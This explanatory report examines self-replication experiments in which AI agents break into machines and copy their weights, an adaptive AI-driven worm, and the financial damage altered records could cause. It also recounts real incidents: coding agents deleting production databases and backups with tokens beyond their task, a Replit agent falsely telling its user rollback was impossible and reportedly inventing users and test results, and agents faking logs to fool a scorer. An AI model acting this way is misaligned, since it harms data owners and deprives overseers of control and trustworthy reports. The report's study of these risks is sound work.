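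Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and got the copy to respond in two. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but then usually failed to get a proper response from the installed model. Opus 4.6 took control and moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 of the copies worked. Since Opus 4 could already break into a target this easy, nearly all of the later progress was in moving and starting a very large program.

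Many runs with the open-weight models failed at the break-in. Qwen3.6-27B got full control in 28 of 48 runs and made a working copy in 16 of those. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the most runs failed when one part of the agent handed the copying over to another. Many runs failed after that because the agent reached the limit on how much text it could keep in view, or because a transfer took too long. Air and colleagues do not regard these failures as limits of the model's ability, and they had not tuned the supporting software for any particular model, so their success rates may well be too low. AISI has found a similar effect in its own tests, where raising the cap on an agent's computing changed how capable it appeared.

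### A chain across four countries

A copy that cannot copy itself would spread no further than the original can reach. Palisade therefore started new runs from the saved state of successful copies and gave them targets with different flaws. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs on the second jump and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. Each of these runs began from an earlier success, so the chance of completing all three jumps is the product of the three success rates, 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand.

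A separate demonstration ran from start to finish without saved states. Air and colleagues rented four machines from cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a vulnerable web application on three of them. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. The model broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instruction. The copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy to the one in India. The three jumps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still able to continue.

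This was real replication over the public internet between machines with different owners, and distance did not prevent it. The test produced only one chain, so it can't establish a success rate. If each jump had a 33% chance of success, the model's rate against the first target, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also arranged for each machine to lead to the next victim and made sure every victim had a suitable chip.

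In some of Palisade's other runs, the agent did not transfer the Qwen weights from the first machine. It worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that they were public on Hugging Face, and downloaded them to the target from there. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Once a developer has published a model's weights, protecting the file against theft is pointless, and a very large transfer out of the first machine is no longer a reliable warning sign.

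### A worm that runs on stolen chips

Palisade told its agent which machines to target, but a team led from the University of Toronto gave its agent a whole network to explore. The team's worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it finds. Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks used. Repairing one flaw is much less effective against a worm that can look for another.

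The test network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave them weaknesses common in real company networks and isolated the network from the outside. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human involvement. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and put copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average was about five.

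The worm copied itself to 62% of the network and took control of 70%. The paper gives 73.8% for machines exploited, but that figure is the 23.1 exploited machines divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, not by the 33 machines in the network.

Most office equipment cannot run a language model, so the worm installs the model only on captured machines with a suitable chip. On weaker machines, it installs only connecting software, which sends questions to a captured machine that runs the model. The 20.4 copies therefore include some that contain no weights and would stop working if they lost contact with a model. This is a looser standard than Palisade's, which required every copy to include the full model. Running the model on only some machines lets the worm spread much further, and Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine controls the rest, because the reasoning happens on several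 of them. It also gives defenders a reason to find the machines with chips first.

The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model was trained. It read the security notices while it was running and worked out attacks from them. Organisations use such notices to repair their systems, but many take weeks or months to do so.

This worm is an example of misuse rather than rogue AI, and the study by Guan and colleagues provides no evidence on whether an AI system would start such an attack on its own. It does show that the attack no longer technically requires the involvement of a large AI company. The researchers limited the worm's spread and left out features that would have made it harder to detect. They have also kept the code private, withheld parts of the method and informed the Canadian government.

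### Why small open-weight models matter

Besides cutting off an agent, a company that provides a model can train it to refuse, limit how fast it works and watch for suspicious requests. None of these measures applies to a worm that carries its own model or runs it on chips it has taken over. Guan and colleagues add that the attacker pays nothing for each new infection, since the victims supply the computing power.

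Self-copying is most worrying in small models because more machines can run them. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, but they expect the number of possible hosts to grow as companies install more chips and capable models get smaller. Two Qwen models of the same size give an idea of how quickly small models are improving. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%.

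Earlier research had mostly dismissed models this small as too weak for serious hacking. Guan and colleagues think a model that fits on one chip can reason well enough but knows too few technical facts, which the surrounding software can supply. Their results fit this explanation and mean that testing a small model on its own can badly underestimate what it would do with better support.

The gap between open and closed models has also been shrinking. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability, such as the one that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

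A closed model could also install a small open model as a stand-in. Air and colleagues mention this as a way a rogue system might get around the problem of its own size, and their runs with Claude and GPT show that the installation step works. The stand-in would be less capable than the system that installed it, but an operator who switched off the original would still have to deal with the smaller model.

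### Were the targets too easy?

The targets in Palisade's tests were hardly protected. Each had one simple flaw, and the login details were stored in the application. Real companies use firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that detects intruders, and an attacker usually has to take several more steps to get from a web application to the machine running it. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The Toronto network was larger and more varied, but the researchers had also chosen its weaknesses.

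*The Last Ones*, an older test from the UK institute AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of Palisade's self-replication runs, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. In the spring of 2026, a model could therefore be very good at copying itself onto an easy machine and still get only halfway through a modest company network.

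By the end of the year, AI models could break into hardened networks in tests. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than *The Last Ones*, and its builders did not plant a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed through a security review. The security firm SpecterOps helped the institute design, build and secure it, which took five months according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

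OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its 12 successes would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%, though it may not always succeed.

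This is good evidence against the claim that AI agents can only break into systems with a planted weakness, but it does little to counter the claim that they have only faced undefended ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the public version would not behave the same way. A security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and cut it off, although OpenAI's agents moved faster than that at Hugging Face.

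Zero Energy also tested breaking in rather than copying. A model that can take over such a network could probably install an open-weight model on a suitable machine inside it, since Opus 4.6 managed the installation in 29 of the 35 cases where it had control. Getting its own weights out of OpenAI would be a different task, and the company now has strong reasons to watch for such an attempt.

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have the right chips and that an agent can reach and break into. The Toronto worm searched a network of only 33 machines, and Palisade's agents did not have to search at all.

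## How AI agents delete or alter stored data

A self-copying AI system can damage stored records only if one of its copies reaches them. In the deletions documented so far, authorised agents deleted data by mistake, and they needed little skill to reach the records because someone had already set them to work close by.

Four conditions recur in these cases. An agent holds or finds a credential, and that credential permits more than the task requires. The system carries out a destructive request without a second approval, and the deletion also removes the backups, or at least every backup the owner can see.

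The last condition matters most for recovery. The chance of losing the data for good is

P(both lost) = P(original lost) × P(backup lost | original lost),

where the second factor is the chance of losing the backup once the original has gone. Suppose the original and the backup each have a 1% chance of loss in a given year. If the two losses are independent, the owner loses both in about one year in 10,000. If deleting the original always deletes the backup, the second factor is 1 and the owner loses both in one year in 100.

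### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

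The agent found a token that would let it do this in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he did not know that it could also delete volumes and, with them, a company's records. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access the company offers. Crane complained that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists several but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

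The agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request. Anyone deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the older interface that the agent used had no such delay. The backups were also lost because Railway stored them in the same volume. The agent had written instructions not to take destructive steps unasked, but nothing in Railway's system enforced them.

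On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records held by Stripe, a payments company. Stripe kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

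### Conflicting reports of permanent loss

Several accounts report that PocketOS never got all its data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says Railway recovered data but still reports a three-month gap.

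These accounts match Crane's situation when he wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion. His best copy was three months old, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data were back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. The data came from disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again.

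The later accounts are more convincing. Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to hide any data that was still missing. By the end of the 30 hours, the service was running again on old data, but recovering the full data took about two days. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* also makes this distinction.

Other Railway customers had less luck. In a support thread titled *URGENT*, the company told someone who had wiped a live database that it kept no internal copies it could restore in that situation. A forum reply told another customer, docrocket-mad, that Railway could do nothing without backups the customer had set up. docrocket-mad then cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for similar help. Both customers had emptied a database rather than deleted the volume that stored it, which may explain the different answers. Even so,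 customers could not have relied on Railway having a copy like the one that saved PocketOS.

### What Replit's agent wrote about itself

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online platform for writing software. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent to make no changes, but he complained that Replit had no way to enforce such a freeze. The agent also had access to the live database while it was developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

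Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a code freeze. It replied that it had, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune (2025) also quotes the agent as saying, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

These replies are poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because it had destroyed all earlier versions. The rollback worked when he tried it, and Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that rollbacks included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told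 Fortune that he should have challenged it.

The PocketOS agent's "confession" needs the same caution. Crane could check the list of broken rules against the actual rules, but he had no similar way to check the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

### An approved deletion at DataTalks.Club

The person in charge can also approve the step that deletes the data. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the course platform and two and a half years of students' work on 26 February.

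Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began building a second one. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop and did not notice when the agent replaced the new state file with it. The agent then suggested having Terraform delete everything in the state file, which would be simpler than removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought that made sense and let it go ahead, but the state file now listed the live platform.

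Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but several later decisions also contributed. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that he had been running the agent with its permission checks switched off. He had also put a new project into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

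Grigorev had not expected the automatic backups to disappear with the database. Amazon, his cloud provider, found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent and now keeps backups that do not depend on the database or Terraform.

Some owners lose data permanently. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

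### Cyera's count of 188 cases

Individual stories can't show how common such damage is. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count cases. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 (incident databases, the security press, research and online discussions). They cleaned and sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

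The figure of 188 is uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev also describe these 188 incidents as the ones that involved companies' production environments, which is a different criterion. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 in total. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference or give an error rate for the model's sorting.

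Some of the examples fit poorly. Several are complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and one concerns a user's Windows computer. Another is an exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services, which seems to have come from badly configured storage rather than an agent's actions. The PocketOS entry lists the data loss as permanent, although Crane and Railway had announced a month earlier that the data had been recovered.

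Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. That does not make the cases false, and Halamish and Tokarev may be right that companies don't disclose many others. But like METR's list of incidents, the count doesn't show how often agents fail. The number of cases rose sharply in December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents, though greater public attention could also have contributed.

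The most useful figure is the 65 incidents of deletion and code destruction, most of them involving coding agents. Even if many of these reports were wrong or duplicated, the rest would still show that the problem extends well beyond three famous cases and one company's product.

### What these mistakes reveal about a rogue AI

None of the agents at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club copied itself or tried to avoid being switched off. Grigorev was watching his agent and could have stopped it. The PocketOS agent came closest to a breakout, because it used a token that nobody had given it for the task and reached production while working on a staging job, but it was still trying to complete a routine task.

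The cases show that destroying records can be the easiest step in the chain. Each agent needed only one credential with enough access, and it finished deleting before anyone could respond. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A rogue AI with the same access could do the same damage as quickly.

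Owners had given these agents access to the data, whereas an escaped system would have to break in or steal credentials at each organisation, and might not succeed. The agents also deleted the backups by accident. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered because their cloud providers held copies that the agents could not access with their credentials. A system trying to destroy records would have a reason to target those copies too, and accidental deletions do not show whether they would survive.

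### NotPetya as a measure of mass destruction

NotPetya, a worm that contained no AI, is the best guide to what self-spreading software can do across many organisations. It broke out on 27 June 2017 through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. It then moved through company networks using stolen credentials and known flaws in Windows. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help because its makers had included no working way to recover the data. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

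Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Much of it fell on companies far from Ukraine, and the worm even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, while much of the business ran by hand.

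Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on luck. The company kept the directory that controlled access to its network on about 150 servers, which copied their contents to one another. This protected the directory if a few servers failed, but NotPetya wiped all the connected servers at once. Greenberg found that a single copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken the server offline before the worm arrived. PocketOS also lost its backups along with the original data, though on a smaller scale.

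NotPetya shows that software does not need to be intelligent to destroy data on a mass scale. An AI system that spread as widely could cause comparable losses without a new way of deleting files. It might also find a different way into each network, as the Toronto worm did in tests. But NotPetya is not evidence that an AI system would start such an attack. NotPetya was also small enough to run on ordinary office computers, and most capable models are too large for that.

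### Deletion and silent alteration

People noticed these deletions quickly. Grigorev's website would not load, and PocketOS's customers had people waiting at the counter. An alteration may go unnoticed because the system keeps working. An agent that can delete a record can often change it too, so the lack of famous cases of alteration is not evidence that changing records is harder.

Lemkin's experience with Replit is one of the few well-known examples. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) reports that he said the agent had invented 4,000 users and produced false reports and test results that hid faults in the code. This claim rests on his own account. He worked with the agent for many hours a day, so he was well placed to notice, but someone who only read its reports might have believed them.

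The strongest evidence of falsified logs is still OpenAI's July incident, in which some agents faked log entries to fool a scorer. Those entries were records of the agents' own work, not a company's financial accounts.

Halamish and Tokarev count 23 "silent integrity failures", including invented records and changes that quietly undid people's work. Their main example is an agent that fabricated progress reports to hide failures, but they name no organisation where this happened. The public evidence is therefore limited and includes no well-documented case of an agent quietly corrupting a company's financial records for weeks or months.

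Cyera's figures also can't establish that alteration is rarer than deletion, because changes that nobody notices go unreported. If people reported every deletion but only one in three silent alterations, the 23 reported alterations would mean that 69 had occurred, slightly more than the 65 deletions.

Some unwanted changes look legitimate. In a complaint that Halamish and Tokarev cite, a user told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. The agent instead moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from one of the user's accounts to another. It used the owner's access, so the transfer would have looked normal to the exchange and to anyone else who didn't know what the user had asked for.

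Someone can expose a false record by comparing it with a second one. PocketOS could see which customers were missing from its restored database because Stripe was still billing them. If the agent had changed a few prices or booking dates instead of deleting everything, nobody at PocketOS would have had an immediate reason to check the records.

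## What happens when financial records are changed or lost

Banks find errors much as PocketOS found its missing customers, by comparing their records with someone else's. Most money exists only as entries in ledgers, which are records of who owns and owes what. Several institutions usually record the same payment, so someone who falsifies one ledger leaves the true figure in others. Finding that figure can take days, and a bank that can't trust its own records may have to stop making payments in the meantime.

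### Money as entries in ledgers

A bank deposit is a debt. If a customer's balance is 1,000, the bank's ledger records that the bank owes that customer 1,000. Banks also have their own accounts at the central bank, and the balances are their reserves.

A payment between two customers of the same bank needs only two changes to that bank's ledger. If the customers use different banks, the payer's bank also has to transfer reserves to the recipient's bank, which is called settlement. Otherwise, the recipient's bank would owe its customer more without having received anything.

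In the United States, banks settle most of their large payments through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve operates. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explain that a payment takes effect when Fedwire receives the sending bank's request. The receiving bank's reserves rise immediately, even if its own computers are down. The payment is also final, which lets the receiving bank pass the money on without worrying that somebody will cancel the payment, but it also means that correcting a false entry doesn't bring back money that has already moved.

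Many smaller payments settle in batches. If Bank A's customers owe Bank B's customers 900 and are owed 700 in return, Bank A can send Bank B the difference of 200. The settlement shows the net total of 200, but not whether each payment in the batch was correct.

Banks check individual payments by reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same transactions to find differences. For example, a bank can compare its ledger with its statement from the central bank, or with another bank's list of the payments between them.

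### A payment of 400 recorded as 40

Suppose Ana, a customer of Bank A, pays 400 to Ben, a customer of Bank B. After the payment settles, someone changes Bank A's record of it to 40 and adjusts Ana's balance to match.

| Record | Original entry | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A: taken from Ana's account | 400 | 40 |
| Central bank: moved from Bank A to Bank B | 400 | 400 |
| Bank B: added to Ben's account | 400 | 400 |

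Ana now appears to have 360 too much. When the banks compare records, they find

difference = 400 − 40 = 360.

Comparing Bank A's record with Bank B's shows that something is wrong, but not which record is false. Here the central bank's record supports Bank B's, and Ben's invoice to Ana would too. If someone had instead altered the payment before Bank A sent it, only 40 would have moved and all three ledgers would agree. The error could then be found only by comparing them with Ana's original instruction.

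False entries inside a single bank can be harder to find. Suppose Carla has 1,000 at Bank A and Dan has 500. Someone lowers Carla's balance to 640 and raises Dan's to 860. The two accounts still add up to 1,500, so checking the bank's total deposits won't reveal the change. Bank B's records won't reveal it either, because no money entered or left Bank A.

Bank A can still catch the change by recalculating each account separately:

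closing balance = opening balance + payments in − payments out.

Carla's account fails this test by 360. But if the intruder has also recorded a fake transfer of 360 from Carla to Dan, both accounts pass. Carla may then be the only person who knows that she never made the transfer, so the bank depends on her to notice it on her statement.

### Synapse and the missing $85 million

The collapse of Synapse in 2024 is a real example of ledgers that did not agree, though it involved no AI system or cyberattack. Synapse was an American company that connected consumer finance apps to the banks that held the users' money. The banks kept much of this money in pooled accounts and relied on Synapse's records to know how much belonged to each person.

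Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and the following month more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee, reported in June that customers' balances totaled $265 million but the banks held only about $180 million for them. She later estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million.

Comparing the totals revealed the shortfall but not whose money was missing. Identifying the affected customers required a reliable record for each one, and the banks had left much of this record-keeping to Synapse. At the end of the year, some customers were still without most of their savings. Government deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed.

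An attack on a bank's ledger would probably leave more records to work from than there were in the Synapse case, since an ordinary bank keeps its own record of each customer's account. Still, the Synapse case shows how long a dispute over records can last even when nobody is trying to hide the truth.

### False instructions at Bangladesh Bank

Money can also go missing while the ledgers agree. In February 2016, thieves sent payment instructions for the Bangladesh central bank's account at the New York Fed, in the bank's name, over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats*, they tried to take $1 billion over a weekend.

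Most of the attempted theft failed. Eisenbach and colleagues write that more than $100 million left the account, while the R Street Institute's *Toward a global norm against manipulating integrity of financial data* puts the theft at $81 million. The difference is mainly a payment of about $20 million to Sri Lanka that banks stopped and returned.

The New York Fed's ledger correctly recorded the payments, and each one matched an instruction that had arrived through the normal channel. However, thieves had sent those instructions in Bangladesh Bank's name. Staff in Dhaka could have spotted the fraud by comparing the payments with the ones they had ordered, but the thieves had also interfered with the printer that produced the bank's paper record of its SWIFT messages. The staff later discovered the fraud, which did not by itself recover the money.

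This theft shows that an intruder with a bank's credentials can cause a large loss without falsifying any balances. People carried it out, and it is not evidence about what an AI system would do.

### How long a false entry can last

To make the false entry of 40 permanent, an intruder would have to change the records at Bank A, Bank B and the central bank, then deal with any records Ana and Ben had kept. These records are on different systems with different credentials. An AI system that spread widely might reach several of them, but it would have to make consistent changes in all of them before anyone compared two. Causing confusion seems much easier than permanently changing the record of a payment.

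This protection comes from records made by separate parties. A bank's own backup site adds little because it usually copies the main ledger automatically, including any false entries. Fewer outside parties record transfers within a single bank, as Carla's case shows.

Intruders may have plenty of time to change records. Eisenbach and colleagues cite 2020 IBM figures showing that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. That average covers all kinds of breaches, and customers checking their accounts would often notice an altered balance sooner. But the longer an intruder has had access, the more entries the bank has to doubt once it discovers the breach.

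Checking the records takes time even if most are correct. Suppose a bank has a million payments to reconcile and software matches 99.5% of them. People would have to examine the other 5,000. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,250 hours, or about three days for a team of 50 working eight hours a day. These numbers are invented, and a real bank might do better or much worse. *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial System* (Dark Reading, 2020) quotes New York Fed researchers calling the reconciliation after such an attack "unprecedented". Even if a bank eventually recovers every correct figure, its inability to pay for three days can do a lot of damage.

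### When a large bank stops paying

Since payments are final, a bank that doubts its ledger has good reason not to send any. But other banks may continue to pay it, because Fedwire adds their payments to the bank's reserves whether or not the bank's computers are working. The bank then accumulates money that it would normally have paid to others. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged the buildings and communications of many banks in lower Manhattan.

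Eisenbach and colleagues estimated the effect of such a stoppage today using Fedwire records from 2018. The system carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day that year, and the five most active banks accounted for close to half of it. For each day, the researchers removed all the payments that one of these five banks had sent and left everyone else's unchanged. They then calculated the reserves that each of the other banks would have had at the end of the day, and counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell below

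threshold = average over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much the bank's reserves normally vary. Take a bank with average reserves of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $1 billion, which gives a threshold of $8 billion. If it really ended the day with $10 billion, but $3 billion of that had come from the attacked bank, it would have been left with $7 billion and would count as impaired.

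The loss of one top-five bank's payments impaired an average of 6% of the other institutions. Those institutions held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's, because the largest banks mostly pay each other. The journal version of the study, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives a lower average of 31% of the network.

An impaired bank is unusually short of reserves for one evening, so neither figure means that a third of the banking system would fail. The Federal Reserve could lend such a bank more reserves, but the basic scenario excludes such loans. It also assumes that other banks carry on as normal, which may be optimistic. If banks hold on to their own money instead, the number of impaired banks barely rises, but the value of the withheld payments can exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP.

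Longer stoppages cause much larger shortfalls. In the 2018 data, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeated the exercise with 2020 data and found that the shortfall rose from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion. It also found that an attack in late February or early March 2020, when the pandemic was upsetting markets, would have had about 50% more impact than one later that year. Even a rogue AI that did not time its attack could strike during a crisis by chance.

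Customers might also withdraw their money. In an ordinary bank run, people rush to withdraw because those who come first get paid. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that this incentive is weaker if the attacked bank can't pay anyone. But customers don't know which other banks the attack has reached, so they may withdraw from healthy banks.

The study's most relevant scenario for self-spreading software is an attack on a company that provides services to many banks. In this scenario, disabling all the clients of one large provider for a day impaired an average of 60% of banks, measured by assets. The 2025 article cites research by Kotidis and Schreft, who found the predicted dynamics in a real cyberattack on an American service provider. But no cyberattack had caused a crisis across the US financial system by January 2025, and none of these studies estimates how likely one is.

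### The European scenarios

The New York Fed studies measure missing payments, but doubt about the records can also do harm. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, explored this in *Systemic cyber risk* (2020). It worked through three hypothetical incidents and asked what would turn each from a technical failure into a financial crisis.

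In the first case, a faulty software update at a large bank corrupts a night's payment data, and staff can't bring account balances up to date before the next day. Millions of transactions go unprocessed, customers can't see their balances, and a false rumour spreads online that hackers are responsible. People start withdrawing money from other banks. Technicians eventually discover that the update had put the data into a format the bank's software couldn't read, but the bank could not prove quickly enough that nobody had falsified the balances.

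In the second, intruders spend months inside a bank without anyone noticing. They tamper with its backup and recovery procedures, then make unauthorised payments and wipe the balances of a large number of accounts. The bank tells people it expects to restore its data, but its recovery plan no longer works, and it has to build new systems while payments pile up. The outcome depends largely on whether people believe their balances are gone for good. The ESRB therefore suggested looking into "data vaulting", the idea behind Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme for keeping protected copies of account data.

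The third scenario is closest to silent alteration. Attackers change some of the prices and positions that traders see, including those from a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Because many of the figures are still correct, nobody recognises the problem at first. Traders stop trusting the numbers and sell, prices fall, and the authorities mistake this for an ordinary change in market opinion. The ESRB thought that such an attack could stop markets for several days but was unlikely to cause a full financial crisis.

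These scenarios are hypothetical, and the ESRB chose details that would make them severe. It also examined real cases that stayed contained, such as a 2018 attack in which criminals stole $13.5 million from Cosmos Bank in India and wiped traces of what they had done. The ESRB concluded that thieves are less likely to set off a crisis than attackers who want to destroy data.

An AI system might fit neither description. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test worked, and any damage to records was incidental. The faulty-update scenario suggests that motive may matter less to customers than whether the bank can tell which balances are right.

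### A proposed ban on manipulating financial data

In March 2017, a year after the Bangladesh Bank theft, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, proposed an international agreement to protect financial records. *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017) asked the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt it. Each state would promise not to deliberately tamper with financial institutions' data or algorithms, and not to knowingly support anyone who did. The promise would apply in both war and peace.

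Altered data can be harder to repair than an interrupted service. One reason is settlement finality. If a bank has made final payments based on false balances, correcting the balances does not undo the payments, and the law does not let the bank simply reverse them.

Maurer and colleagues argue that shared interest gives states a reason to agree. A damaged power grid mostly hurts one country and its neighbours, but a major bank's failure could hurt the attacker's own economy too. They add that the United States reportedly held back from cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems. They accept that some states have little stake in the global economy and that criminals and terrorists would ignore the agreement.

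A rogue AI would ignore the ban too, and if it acted without any state's support, no state would have broken the ban. A second part of the proposal would be more useful. It obliges states to respond promptly when another state asks for help against manipulation that comes from or passes through their territory. The country under attack would not first have to prove who was responsible. In RAND's exercises, participants' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, so a duty to help that applies before anyone knows the culprit could save time. This duty would only work if the assisting state could find and stop the activity.

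### Warnings about advanced AI in 2026

The earlier studies mostly considered one bank or one supplier at a time. In 2026, financial authorities began to worry that advanced AI would increase the chance of trouble in many places at once. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Yong (2026) calls the newest models a game changer for cyber threats. These models can find serious flaws and carry out multi-step attacks, which reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs. Yong also expects them to help defenders find flaws sooner and respond faster.

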